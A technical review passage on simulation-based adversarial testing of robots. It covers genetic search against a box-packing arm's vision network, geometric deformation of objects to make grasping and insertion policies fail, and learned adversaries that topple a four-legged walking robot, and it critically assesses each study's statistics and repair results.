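The robustness value is worth checking before the team changes the algorithm. If it mixes units, the team can score the parts separately. If it has plateaus, as with the gears, a method that moves downhill has no slope to follow there. If it has many local minima, global methods such as dual annealing are safer than Nelder–Mead.

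These tendencies come from a few dozen requirements, most of them on systems much simpler than a robot, and the reversal on the fuel controller shows how easily they can change. With a fixed budget, it is probably wiser to split the simulations between two dissimilar methods than to use only the one that did best on another benchmark.

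## A box-packing robot guided by a neural network

In many industrial robots a neural network only locates the objects in a camera image, and conventional software moves the arm. Either part can cause a failure, and a search that concentrates on one can miss faults in the other. In *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators*, Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) tested such a robot with MARTENS, a tool that combines a genetic search with NVIDIA's photorealistic robot simulator. They developed MARTENS with Sycodal, a Montréal robotics company.

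The robot, a Kinova Link 6 arm, takes three cardboard boxes off a conveyor belt and sets them on a pallet. A fixed camera above the belt takes a picture, and YOLOv8, a standard object-detection network, estimates the centre and rotation of each box. The arm picks up the box with the highest detection confidence, sets it down and returns, and the camera takes a new picture. This repeats until the network detects no more boxes. A test fails if a box ends up more than 5 degrees out of line with the pallet, or more than half its own size away from its target.

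Humeniuk and colleagues tested two versions of the robot. One has a suction gripper and handles 17 by 14 cm boxes. The other has a parallel gripper, with two jaws that close on the box, and handles 12 by 8 cm boxes. Each version has its own vision network, trained on simulated images.

On new simulated images, both networks reached a mean average precision of 0.98 out of 1. This usual score for object detectors depends on how many objects the network finds and how well its outlines overlap the true ones. It is lenient for a packing robot. An outline of the larger box that is 5 degrees off still overlaps the true outline by about 92%, which counts as correct at nine of the ten overlap thresholds used to calculate the score.

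### How the search builds a scene

Each test is a list of ten numbers: two coordinates and a rotation for each of the three boxes, plus the brightness of the light. The boxes can lie anywhere on a strip of about 40 by 92 cm, turned by up to 30 degrees either way. In a valid scene, the boxes don't overlap and the camera can see all of them. The boxes always lie flat at the same height, so the search can't cover stacked, tilted or crushed boxes.

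The search starts with 40 random scenes. It runs each one and gives it a fitness, which is higher the further the network's estimates are from the true positions and rotations:

F = 0.5 × (largest position error ÷ 1 cm) + 0.5 × (largest rotation error ÷ 1°)

Suppose the network misplaces the three boxes by 4, 8 and 3 mm and misjudges their rotations by 2, 1 and 6 degrees. The fitness uses the largest position error and the largest rotation error, which here come from different boxes, giving 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.4. A centimetre counts as much as a degree. Humeniuk and colleagues treat an estimate as wrong if it is off by more than 1 cm or 5 degrees, so an error at the rotation limit adds five times as much as one at the position limit. The formula therefore pushes the search mainly towards rotation errors.

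Scenes with high fitness become parents. In crossover, which has a rate of 0.9, the search cuts two parents' lists at the same random place and swaps the ends. If the cut comes after the sixth number, one child gets its first two boxes from one parent and its third box and lighting from the other. A cut within a box's three numbers can give that box a pose that neither parent had. If a child's boxes overlap, the search gives it a low fitness, so it is unlikely to become a parent.

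Mutation has a probability of 0.4 and either changes some of the numbers by 10%, up or down, or replaces one box with a randomly placed one. The size of a 10% change depends on the starting value, so a box at 30 degrees turns by 3 degrees, but a box at 1 degree turns by only 0.1 degrees. A 10% change also never turns a box from a clockwise to an anticlockwise angle, so larger changes have to come from replacement or crossover.

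Finally, the search removes near-duplicates. It treats each scene's list as a ten-dimensional vector and drops one of any two scenes whose vectors point in almost the same direction (a cosine distance below 0.1). Random testing uses the same filter to keep the comparison fair.

Each run is limited to 220 tests. The first 40 are random, and the remaining 180 allow only four or five generations of 40, which is very few for a genetic search.

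### Results with the two grippers

Humeniuk and colleagues ran both methods five times with each gripper. The table groups the tests by whether the vision output was correct to within 1 cm and 5 degrees. In three rows, the published counts add up to slightly less than the total.

| Gripper and method | Tests | Vision right, passed | Vision wrong, passed | Vision wrong, failed | Vision right, failed |
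|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction, random | 1,093 | 531 | 26 | 510 | 22 |
| Suction, search | 1,082 | 243 | 45 | 782 | 12 |
| Parallel, random | 1,100 | 1,038 | 33 | 9 | 18 |
| Parallel, search | 1,084 | 935 | 112 | 12 | 22 |

With the suction gripper, the robot failed 794 of 1,082 search-generated tests (73%) and 532 of 1,093 random ones (49%). Two or three random scenes would probably have been enough to show that the robot could fail. The search is more useful here as a source of training images, since it produced about 50% more failures from nearly the same number of tests.

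With the parallel gripper, 34 of 1,084 tests generated by search failed (3.1%), compared with 27 of 1,100 random tests (2.5%). Humeniuk and colleagues report this as 26% more failures, but the difference is only seven tests and could easily be due to chance.

The search achieved what its fitness function rewards, raising the number of tests with a wrong vision output from 42 to 124 with the parallel gripper. But only 12 of those 124 tests failed, compared with 782 of 827 with suction. The reason is probably mechanical. A suction cup holds a box at the angle of first contact, so a 6-degree rotation error in the image becomes a 6-degree error on the pallet. The parallel gripper's two flat jaws align the box with themselves as they close, which corrects a small error before the arm sets the box down. Humeniuk and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two versions also differ in their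 boxes and networks.

The suction version's vision was also much worse to begin with, wrong in 49% of random scenes compared with 4% for the parallel version. One possible cause is that the training images showed boxes turned by at most 25 degrees, while the test scenes included rotations of up to 30. About 42% of random scenes should contain at least one box outside the training range. That can't be the whole explanation, because the parallel version's network had the same training range and made far fewer errors.

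The failures found by search were also more varied than those found by random testing, according to Humeniuk and colleagues. They measured variety as the average distance between each failed scene and the failed scene least like it. The average was 0.49 for the search and 0.41 for random testing with suction. This average tends to rise with the number of failures, so part of the difference may only reflect the search's larger set of failures. The number of distinct combinations of failure types hardly differed, at 7.8 per run for the search and 7.6 for random testing.

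### Failures despite correct vision

A fitness function based on vision error doesn't measure failures in the rest of the system. If the network locates all three boxes exactly and the arm then drops one, the fitness is zero and the search is unlikely to breed from that scene. With suction, the search found 12 failures with correct vision, and random testing found 22. The search found fewer because it produced less than half as many tests with correct vision. The failure rates among those tests were similar, at 4.7% in the search and 4.0% in random testing.

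Humeniuk and colleagues scored tests by vision error because it gives a finer measure than pass or fail. The margins in the requirements would also have given a finer measure, much like a robustness value. These margins are 5 degrees minus the placed box's rotation error, and half the box's size minus its distance from the target. They shrink whatever the cause of the error.

The failures with correct vision exposed two design faults. With either gripper, the arm sometimes shook just before placing a box and set it down crooked. The Sycodal engineers traced this to the motion software, which can get stuck near a singularity, a posture in which the joints can't easily produce the required hand movement. They suggested moving the joints directly in such postures, or waiting briefly for the arm to settle. The other fault affected only the parallel gripper, whose jaws didn't fit between boxes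 that were too close together. The engineers proposed speeding up the conveyor to spread the boxes out, or pushing a box clear before picking it up.

The second fault is more likely than the shaking to occur on a real robot, because it results from the width of the jaws. The shaking may not occur on a real arm, because the arm would use Kinova's motion software instead of the simulator's.

The engineers concluded that suction was generally better, although it had failed far more often before the repair. Kim also found that suction did better in simulation, succeeding 74% of the time, compared with 33% for a parallel gripper. But this comparison doesn't settle which gripper is better, because the suction tests left out friction, size, shape and centre of mass, which include some of the strongest predictors of failure for the parallel gripper.

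### Repair and replay

To repair the robot's vision, Humeniuk and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on images from the failed tests and from near-failures, in which the vision was wrong but the robot still completed the task. For each gripper, they fine-tuned one network on images from the searched tests and another on images from the random tests, then replayed each set of tests with the network trained on it.

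Only four of the 1,603 replayed tests failed after the repair. Before it, 1,387 of the tests had failed and the rest were near-failures, so the repair fixed over 99% of the original failures. This figure mostly reflects the suction version. In the parallel gripper's searched tests, two of the original 34 failures remained, a repair rate of about 94%.

The repair also reduced the number of failures that occurred despite correct vision from 74 to four, although the motion software was the same. Humeniuk and colleagues explain that more precise vision can compensate for flaws in the control. For example, a rotation estimate that is 4 degrees off counts as correct, but another 2 degrees of slip during placement makes the test fail. Vision and control errors therefore probably combined to cause many of the 74 failures, and they would have been classified differently under a stricter limit on vision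 error.

Chance may also account for some of the improvement. Because the simulator doesn't always give the same result, Humeniuk and colleagues reran each remaining failure five times. But they do not report rerunning the original tests with the old network, which would have shown how many failures disappear without any repair.

The larger weakness is that the networks had trained on images of the same scenes used in the replay. Success there shows that a network learned those corrections, but it could still fail if the boxes were moved a few centimetres. A new search against the repaired system, which researchers have tried with walking robots, is stronger evidence. The choice of search matters here too. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a genetic search scored on a surgical robot's movements distinguished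 a faulty controller from its patched version, while random tests showed almost no difference.

Humeniuk and colleagues could also have run the network repaired on random failures on the failures found by search, and the network repaired on searched failures on the random ones. This would have tested both networks on scenes they had not trained on.

### Accuracy on real images

Humeniuk and colleagues also collected about 100 labelled photographs of each real installation. On the suction photographs, the repair raised the network's mean average precision only from 0.911 to 0.915, even though it had fixed nearly 800 simulated failures. On the parallel-gripper photographs, the score rose from 0.723 to 0.822.

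They then trained the networks further on 60% of the photographs and kept 20% for a final test, or about 20 images per gripper:

| Starting point | Suction | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard YOLOv8 weights | 0.806 | 0.755 |
| Network trained on simulated images | 0.936 | 0.871 |
| Same network after repair | 0.948 | 0.892 |

Most of the benefit comes from training on simulated images, even without the repair. The repair adds 0.01 to 0.02, too little to be sure of with 20 images. The parallel version's lower scores may be due to lens distortion, which the simulated camera lacked. The simulator also converts positions in the image into exact robot coordinates, so the tests exclude calibration errors. Humeniuk and colleagues had not yet tested the final network on a real robot, so the photographs show how well it detects boxes but not how often the arm would place them correctly.

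### What the tests cost

On a rented cloud computer with one graphics processor, a test with suction took about 280 seconds, so a run of 220 tests takes about 17 hours. With the parallel gripper, a test took 310 seconds and a run about 19 hours. The whole comparison of the two methods, before any repair, comes to about 15 days of computing.

More than 36,000 of Kim's simulations, in which a scripted controller moves a single object, would fit into the same 17 hours. The MARTENS robot has to move three boxes, and its simulator has to produce realistic camera images.

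Computing time matters most when failures are rare. With the parallel gripper, random testing found one failure for every 3.5 hours of computing, and the search found one for every 2.7 hours. The fitness depends only on the camera image and the true positions of the boxes, so the search could have scored many scenes without moving the arm and run the full simulation only on the most promising ones. This would have been much faster but would have missed even more of the control failures.

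Replaying the search's 839 failures and near-failures with suction takes about 65 hours at 280 seconds each, almost four times as long as a new search of 220 tests.

### Later work on vision-guided arms

In *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) tested three networks that find screws for a laptop-refurbishing robot at the Danish Technological Institute. They did not include the robot's arm in the tests. Their tool, PROBE, adds a soft-edged patch of colour to a photograph and varies the patch's position, size, softness and colour. It uses a genetic search to look for patches that reduce the network's confidence or shift the outlines it draws, while changing the image as little as possible.

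PROBE doesn't simulate an arm, so a run could evaluate 20,000 altered images over 500 generations. Between 10.4% and 26.3% of the search's images caused detection errors, compared with 1.5% to 9.9% for random patches. The advantage over random testing is larger than in MARTENS, but PROBE can't measure how many of these errors would make the robot miss a screw. That proportion can vary widely with the gripper, since a wrong vision output led to failure in about 95% of cases with the suction gripper but in only 10 to 20% with the parallel gripper.

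Sarowar and Kim (2026), in *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability*, tested how often accurate pose estimates lead to successful grasps. They ran FoundationPose, a network that estimates an object's pose (its position and orientation), on real photographs and simulated grasps from its estimates. The estimates passed the standard accuracy test in 99.7% of scenes, but only 79.1% of the grasps succeeded. With the true pose, 85.6% succeeded, so perfect estimates would have prevented only about a third of the failures.

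They also found a repair that doesn't require retraining the network. For each possible grasp, the planner simulates 16 plausible poses of the object under several physical conditions, then chooses the grasp that succeeds most often. This raised the success rate to 85.9%, about the same as when the planner is given the true pose. Simulating many poses makes the choice of grasp more tolerant of vision errors, much as the closing jaws probably make the grasp itself more tolerant of a crooked box.

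Tests of the whole task can reveal control faults without searching over vision errors. *Automated Behaviour-Driven Acceptance Testing of Robotic Systems* (2025) checked pick-and-place programs in the same NVIDIA simulator against requirements such as avoiding collisions. The simulator's built-in program always carries objects at a height of 30 cm, so a suction arm sometimes hit the bin with the object it was holding, especially if the bin was tall or the object large. A second robot's gripper slipped more often when objects lay close together, and the arm then sometimes reached abnormal speeds. Some runs with these erratic movements still counted as successful.

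## Searching over the shapes of objects

The box-packing search moved and turned its boxes but never changed their shape. A robot that handles goods from several suppliers will encounter small differences in shape, and a gripper can be sensitive to them. Common robustness tests cover these differences poorly. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark for general-purpose robot models, varies seven things, including lighting, camera position and object layout, but not object shape. *Colosseum V2* (2026), a newer benchmark with 19 kinds of change, does vary object size.

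In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) from Carnegie Mellon University and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology keep the task and the trained policy fixed and deform the object until the policy fails. They call a shape that causes such a failure a CrashShape.

### How the program deforms an object

The object is represented as a mesh, a closed surface made of small triangles. The search moves some of the triangles' corner points (vertices), called handles, and keeps others, called anchors, in place. Moving the handles alone would create spikes in the surface, so the remaining vertices have to move with them.

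To achieve this, the program gives each triangle a 3 × 3 matrix, its Jacobian, that describes how the triangle stretches, shears and turns. It then finds the vertex positions V that minimise

‖LV − ∇ᵀAJ‖² + λ‖KV − T‖²

Here J contains all the matrices, while L, ∇ and A come from the original mesh. The first term is small when the triangles change as their matrices specify. The second is small when the anchors, which K selects from V, are at their fixed positions T. λ sets how strictly the program enforces this. The program adjusts the matrices and solves again until the handles are close to their targets. Because neighbouring triangles share vertices, moving one handle smoothly deforms the surface around it.

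The method comes from APAP, a mesh-editing tool whose second stage uses an image-generating model to make the result look natural. Goel and colleagues left that stage out. It raised the time per shape from 22 seconds to 10 minutes and badly distorted a USB plug, an object that was probably rare in the model's training images.

### Keeping the shape plausible

A person can choose the handles, or a vision-language model, which takes images and text and returns text, can propose them. Goel and colleagues gave GPT-4o four views of the object with numbered points on its surface, along with the points' coordinates. They first prompted it to list groups of points and describe what moving them would do. For a bowl, it suggested changing the width of the rim, the profile of the sides or the depth. They then prompted it to rank the groups, first by whether similar objects exist in the real world and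 then by how useful the groups would be for attacking the policy. GPT-4o did poorly on parts such as USB connectors, but the user can choose the handles for those parts.

Before the search deforms the object, the model selects which part may change. No later step checks whether the finished shape resembles a real product.

A user can also limit the average distance the handles move. If a candidate exceeds the limit, the program shrinks all its displacements by the same factor. For example, if four handles move by 2, 4, 6 and 8 mm, an average of 5 mm, and the limit is 2.5 mm, the program halves each displacement. But a limit on the average lets one handle move 10 mm if the other three don't move. A limit on the largest displacement would be closer to how engineers specify manufacturing tolerances.

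### The search and the failure threshold

The search starts with ten random deformations. The simulator runs the policy on each one many times, from varied starting positions, and the policy's success rate is the shape's score. The search keeps the shapes with the lowest scores, copies them until it has ten again, and adds random displacements to half of each copy's handles. Changing only half the handles preserves some of what made the shape difficult. After ten rounds the search has tried 100 shapes, which takes between half an hour and four hours on one graphics card. The search needs no access to the policy's inner workings.

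A shape counts as a CrashShape if the policy's success rate on it is at most half its success rate on the original object, so one failed run is not enough, unlike in the example of the arm and the post. In the grasping experiments, the policy tries to grasp each shape 64 times, for a total of 6,400 simulated grasps per search.

A score based on 64 attempts still varies considerably by chance, and the search reports the worst of about 100 scores. If the deformations had no effect on an object that the policy grasps half the time, the lowest of 100 scores would still be around 34%. For an object with a true success rate of 25%, the lowest rate allowed in the experiment, there is about a two in three chance that at least one harmless shape would pass as a CrashShape. Rerunning the worst shapes with new trials would remove this bias.

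### Results in simulation

Goel and colleagues tested four policies on three tasks:

- **Grasping.** Contact-GraspNet, a published network, proposes grasps from a point cloud, a set of 3D points measured by depth cameras. The gripper must lift the object and keep hold of it through a 10 cm sideways shake. The tests used 22 household objects from the YCB set, a standard collection.
- **Insertion.** Two policies push a plug into a socket. One receives only positions, such as those of the arm's joints and the target. The other also receives a point cloud. They succeeded with the original plug in 96% and 86% of trials.
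- **Opening a drawer.** This policy also works from positions alone, and its score is how far the drawer opens.

The table shows the largest relative drop in the score, averaged over objects where there are several. For example, a fall from 80% to 20% success is a 75% drop.

| Task | Handles chosen by model | Handles chosen by hand | With displacement limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 76% | 63% | 58% |
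| Insertion, positions only | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| Insertion, point cloud | 78% | 72% | 43% |
| Drawer | 62% | 99% | 45% |

Neither way of choosing handles is consistently better. On the drawer, the handles chosen by hand made the policy fail almost completely, while those chosen by the model produced rougher shapes and a smaller drop in performance.

The last column matters most for plausibility, and two of its four figures fall short of the 50% drop that defines a CrashShape. Goel and colleagues reasonably describe these drops as significant failures, but they don't report how far they allowed the handles to move. A 43% drop would be much more alarming if the handles had moved by a millimetre than if they had moved by a centimetre.

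The two policies that work from positions cannot detect that the object's shape has changed. They make the movements they learned for the original object, and the new shape responds differently. Better vision might help the grasping network, but it wouldn't help these two policies because they don't use images.

Random deformation was a strong baseline. With handles chosen by the vision-language model, it produced a 65% drop in grasping success, compared with 76% for the search. With handles picked at random from the candidate points, the drops were 63% for random deformation and 68% for the search. The search found large drops sooner. With the model's handles, the largest drop found so far, averaged over the ten rounds, was 53% for the search and 38% for random deformation. Some of each drop is probably due to chance, for the reason given above. Random deformations would probably be enough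 for a team that only wants to know whether its grasping policy is sensitive to shape.

### Trials on real robots

For the insertion task, Goel and colleagues 3D-printed the original plug and two CrashShapes, CS-1 and CS-2, and ran 40 trials with each on an xArm 6. The policy succeeded 36 times with the original, nine times with CS-1 and 22 times with CS-2. The success rates were close to those in simulation:

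| Plug | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 90% |
| CS-1 | 25% | 22.5% |
| CS-2 | 45% | 55% |

CS-2 meets the study's threshold for a CrashShape in simulation but not on the real arm, where the success rate was 61% of that for the original shape. It was still clearly harder than the original. This agreement between simulation and the real arm is impressive because the simulation used a different robot, a Franka arm.

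For grasping, the researchers 3D-printed one CrashShape each of a mustard bottle and a screwdriver and ran 20 trials per object on a real Franka arm. The success rate fell from 80% to 30% with the bottle and from 90% to 35% with the screwdriver. The original objects were also 3D-printed, so a difference in material can't explain the drop.

All four printed shapes therefore made the real robot fail more often, and three of them met the threshold. This is good evidence that the failures are not just simulator errors, though four shapes are too few to estimate how often simulated CrashShapes carry over to the real robot. The simulator approximates each shape with a set of simpler convex pieces, and the team printed that approximation of the plugs, so the printed plugs matched the simulation more closely than a factory's plugs would.

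### Repair by fine-tuning

Goel and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the insertion policies further on the failing shapes and the original plug. They made one repaired version of the position-only policy for CS-1 and another for CS-2. They trained the point-cloud policy on five failing shapes at once.

| Repaired on | Tested in | Failing shape, before and after | Original plug, before and after |
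|---|---|---|---|
| CS-1 | simulation | 25% → 88% | 96% → 87.5% |
| CS-1 | real arm | 22.5% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| CS-2 | simulation | 45% → 94% | 96% → 96% |
| CS-2 | real arm | 55% → 82.5% | 90% → 95% |
| Five shapes | simulation | 31% → 81% | 86% → 87% |

The gains are large, just over 60 percentage points for CS-1 in simulation, and they carried over to the real arm without further training on it. The position-only policy improved even though its inputs don't identify which plug the arm is holding. It may have learned a way of inserting the plug that works for both shapes, or its memory of earlier positions may let it react when the plug gets stuck.

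The study's statement that the repair also preserved performance on the original plug is too generous for CS-1, whose failure rate on that plug in simulation rose from 4% to 12.5%. If both figures come from the usual 128 trials, failures rose from about 5 to 16, which chance would not easily explain. On the real arm, the success rate fell from 90% to 85%. That is a difference of only two trials out of 40 and proves little by itself, but it is also a decline. A factory that mostly handles the original plug could lose more from this repair than it gains.

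Every shape in these tests had also been used in the fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues did not test whether the policy repaired on CS-1 could handle CS-2, or run a new search against either repaired policy. Similar failures may therefore remain, as they may with the box-packing robot.

A later master's thesis, Goel's *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (2026), provides evidence on unseen objects for grasping. Because each search takes hours, Goel trained a generative model, CrashGen, on the results of earlier searches. It generates deformations for a new object in seconds, and it produced a failing variant for more than 80% of objects it had not trained on. Goel also fine-tuned one copy of Contact-GraspNet on the original objects alone and another on a mixture of original and deformed ones. On objects that neither copy had trained on, the second did better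 by up to 21% in simulation and up to 30% on a real arm. The extra shapes therefore helped, but a comparison with a policy trained on randomly deformed objects would better test whether it matters that the shapes cause failures.

### Earlier adversarial objects

Before this work, Wang, Tseng and colleagues (2019) designed objects to be hard for a robot to grasp. In *Adversarial Grasp Objects*, they altered cylinders, prisms and bottles and reduced their graspability by 11% to 36%. They measured graspability with a reliability score from the grasp planner Dex-Net 1.0, whereas Goel and colleagues score each shape by running the policy. A random method again did well, as random changes to the vertices worked at least as well as systematic ones on all three kinds of object.

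*EGAD! an Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset* (Morrison, Corke and Leitner, 2020) uses an evolutionary algorithm to fill a grid with objects that vary in shape complexity and grasp difficulty. The dataset contains 2,331 objects, 49 of which were chosen for 3D printing. Because the set is fixed, it is good for comparing robots, but its objects aren't chosen to expose the weaknesses of a particular policy.

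*AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) deforms an object to make one given grasp fail. In a test with a real gripper, a printed soup can held at a force of 20 newtons, but the deformed version slipped out. The grasp stays the same when the shape changes, so a robot that looked at the new can might pick it up differently. Contact-GraspNet can do this in the tests by Goel and colleagues, because it plans a new grasp for every shape.

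*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) provides the most useful comparison of training objects. Its method learns how objects vary within a collection of everyday items, then generates new ones that the current policy is likely to drop. Ren and Majumdar tested three policies per training method on 40 common objects with a real Franka arm. Policies trained with the generated objects succeeded in 95% to 97.5% of grasps, compared with 90% to 92.5% for policies trained with EGAD objects, 90% for those trained with objects assembled at random from simple shapes, and 82.5% to 85% for those trained with no extra objects. Extra training objects therefore helped even when their shapes were unrealistic, though realistic, difficult shapes helped most.

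### Whether such objects occur in practice

The main objection to a CrashShape is that the robot may never encounter it. If every plug on a production line comes from the same mould, the factory learns little about its own robot from a failure on a differently shaped plug.

The constraints help keep the deformed shapes realistic. Smooth deformation rules out spikes and torn surfaces, and anchors can protect the parts of an object that must not change. In their USB example, Goel and colleagues pinned the metal end of the plug with a dense set of anchors, so the search could change only the rest of the plug, which differs between manufacturers. On the real robot, the deformed plug turned in the gripper when it touched the socket, and a differently shaped housing could plausibly cause the same problem.

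The study's measure of deformation provides weaker support. It is the increase in a mesh's complexity, which is based on how sharply the surface bends at each vertex. Complexity rose by only about 0.04 in the CrashShapes for grasping, while the EGAD objects range from 1 to 5. But complexity doesn't depend on size, so a bottle made twice as large has the same complexity even though it may no longer fit in the gripper. Stretching a box doesn't change its complexity either, because its corners remain right angles.

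A policy might also fail because no policy could handle the deformed object. The deformed plugs can be handled, since the repaired policies succeed in most trials. The drawer experiment has no such check, so its 99% drop could mean that the new handle is impossible to grip.

A company could make the search much more relevant by limiting the shape changes to the variation among its own parts. It could measure a few hundred parts or compare its suppliers' drawings, then anchor the surfaces that never vary and let the others move only as far as they do in reality. A CrashShape within those limits would be a credible warning.

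The objection is weaker for a robot that must pick up whatever arrives, but a search is also less necessary to show that such a robot can fail. In *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations* (2026), Contact-GraspNet's top-ranked grasp lifted unfamiliar objects in only about half of the trials. Testing on a crate of ordinary goods would expose that weakness. For such a robot, deformed shapes are more useful for diagnosing failures than for revealing them, because the original object and its CrashShape differ only in geometry. An engineer still has to work out which change in geometry caused the failure.

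## Searching for disturbances that make a walking robot fall

The conditions a walking robot faces can change during a test, whereas a deformed plug keeps the same shape throughout. A foot may slip, an operator may reverse the joystick, or the robot may misjudge its own tilt. Each of these disturbances may be harmless alone but cause a fall if it comes just after another.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for harmful sequences of this kind on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, at ETH Zurich. They tested two learned controllers. They used the simple one, a small network that receives only measurements of the robot's own body, mainly to demonstrate the method. The other has a memory and also receives the height of the surrounding ground. Team CERBERUS used it to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, and it rarely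 fails in the field.

### Why a sequence is harder to search than a scene

A scene in the box-packing search consisted of ten numbers. With the competition controller, the search can change three velocity commands and three orientation angles every 0.02 seconds, or 300 numbers per second, not counting any forces it applies.

Random pushes rarely add up to a dangerous sequence, because a push to the left tends to cancel an earlier push to the right. Suppose a fall takes ten pushes in a row to the left. Ten random pushes all go left about once in 1,000 attempts, and their strengths have to be suitable too.

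The control points that most ARCH tools use would shrink this space, but they suit a walking robot less well. The best moment for a push depends on which feet are on the ground, and the robot changes its steps after each push, so pushes scheduled in advance soon come at the wrong moments. Shi and colleagues instead train a second neural network, the adversary, to choose each disturbance based on the robot's current state. CRLFal works in much the same way on the ARCH systems.

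### How the adversary learns

The adversary receives the same inputs as the controller and outputs the next disturbance. The controller stays fixed while the adversary trains, and the method doesn't need the controller's weights. A manufacturer has those weights and could use them to find the sensor readings most worth disturbing, as *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) does.

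Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary's weights θ to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ (−1 + rₜ) ] − λ · ‖θ₁‖∞ · ‖θ₂‖∞ · …

The sum runs over the time steps until the robot fails, for example by falling or by hitting something with its body. Every step that the robot survives costs the adversary one point, and γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. The auxiliary reward rₜ is

rₜ = c₁·g + c₂·(ωₓ² + ω_y²) + c₃·Σⱼ max(0, |τⱼ|/limitⱼ − 1)

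Here g measures tilt, rising from −1 when the robot stands upright towards 1 as it tips over. ωₓ and ω_y are the speeds at which the body rolls and pitches, and the last term adds up how far each joint's torque τⱼ exceeds its limit.

In one experiment, the weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ were 0.1, 0.05 and 5. With these weights, the adversary receives about −1.1 per step when the robot walks steadily. If the body rocks at 2 radians per second and one joint exceeds its torque limit by 10%, the adversary receives −1 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = −0.4 for that step. It therefore gets useful feedback long before it causes its first fall, much as it would from a robustness value.

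Shi and colleagues also trained adversaries with parts of the reward missing. With the full reward, the adversary learned to topple the robot in 240 training iterations. It took 650 without the tilt and rocking terms and 720 without the torque term, so these terms speed up training but aren't essential. Without the one-point penalty for survival, the adversary never made the robot fall, probably because the unsteady step above would then be worth +0.6, and the adversary could collect more by keeping the robot staggering than by ending the run.

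Training the adversary on the reverse of the controller's own reward also failed. Much of that reward is for following speed commands accurately, so the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly instead of making it fall. A search needs a score based on the failure the tester cares about, and neither this reward nor the box-packing robot's vision errors measured that.

The last term of the objective keeps the disturbances smooth. Without it, the adversary tends to jump between the largest permitted values, which real sensor errors don't do. ‖θᵢ‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit of layer i. For common types of network, the product of these values over all layers limits how strongly the output can react to a change in the input. If three layers have values of 2, 3 and 4, the product is 24, so a change of 0.01 in the inputs can change an output by at most 0.24.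 Because the robot's state mostly changes gradually, limiting this reaction makes the disturbances change gradually too. The factor λ sets how much weight smoothness gets relative to causing a quick fall.

### What the adversary may change

For the competition controller, Shi and colleagues set these ranges:

| Quantity | Permitted range | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | −0.5 to 0.5 m/s | an operator or navigation software |
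| Commanded turning speed | −0.5 to 0.5 rad/s | the same |
| Error in estimated roll, pitch and yaw | −3° to 3° | faulty orientation estimates |
| Force on the feet | −15 to 15 N | stumbling and slipping |

Each value can change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so a full reversal, such as from 0.5 m/s forwards to 0.5 m/s backwards, takes at least 0.4 seconds. A person with a joystick could easily reverse it that quickly. A force of 15 newtons is about the weight of a 1.5 kg object.

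The limit on orientation errors has the best support. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's estimates of its orientation with motion-capture measurements as it walked on a flat indoor floor, and the error peaked at almost 3 degrees. Errors tend to be larger on slippery or uneven ground. Shi and colleagues did not add errors to the joint sensor readings because modern joint sensors are almost free of error.

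The study's findings depend largely on these limits. When Shi and colleagues scaled the adversary's orientation errors down to 2 degrees, the robot did not fall. If they had set the limit at 2 degrees from the start, they might have found no failure, or they might have found a different one, since scaling down an existing adversary is a weaker test than training a new one for the smaller range.

Even when each disturbance stays within a realistic range, the sequence may not be realistic. An orientation error of 3 degrees is fairly common, but an error that grows just as the robot shifts its weight and the operator reverses direction may be very rare. Some searches developed for aircraft account for how likely a sequence is, but this adversary's objective does not. Shi and colleagues call the risk of meeting such failures in operation non-negligible, but their evidence shows only that each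 disturbance occurs, not how often they occur together.

With the ranges above, adversaries limited to commands, orientation errors or forces alone did not make the robot fall when it ran the competition controller, but adversaries that combined any two of these did. Testing each kind of disturbance separately would therefore have missed these failures.

*SafeFall* (2025) offers a way to make the combinations more realistic as well. It identified six causes of failure in experiments with a real humanoid, then simulated one to three of them at a time according to how often they had occurred together. It did this to train a system that predicts falls and limits the damage, but an adversary could use the same records to choose which combinations to try.

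### Results in simulation and on the real robot

On the simple controller, Shi and colleagues compared the adversary with four standard push tests. In all of them, the forces act on the robot's body and stay within 100 newtons along each axis:

- a constant push
- random pushes that change every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength in a new random direction every two seconds
- a single shove lasting 0.2 seconds

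None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

The comparison slightly favours the adversary. It can change its push at every control step, while the standard tests change theirs rarely or not at all, so the standard tests aren't a proper random baseline. The 1,000 trials also exclude the many simulated runs needed to train the adversary.

Two other experiments suggest that the adversary's success doesn't come only from faster changes. In one, Shi and colleagues trained a controller against random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. This controller withstood stronger pushes than one trained without random forces, but a new adversary with the same force limit still made it fall.

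In the other experiment, a hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, by pushing it and changing its commands. Three succeeded, and in their successful attempts the robot stayed up for 4.0 to 11.5 seconds on average. For a fair comparison, Shi and colleagues limited the adversary to five changes a second and withheld the joint readings, which the volunteers couldn't see. The adversary needed 1.38 seconds, or about seven decisions, to topple the robot.

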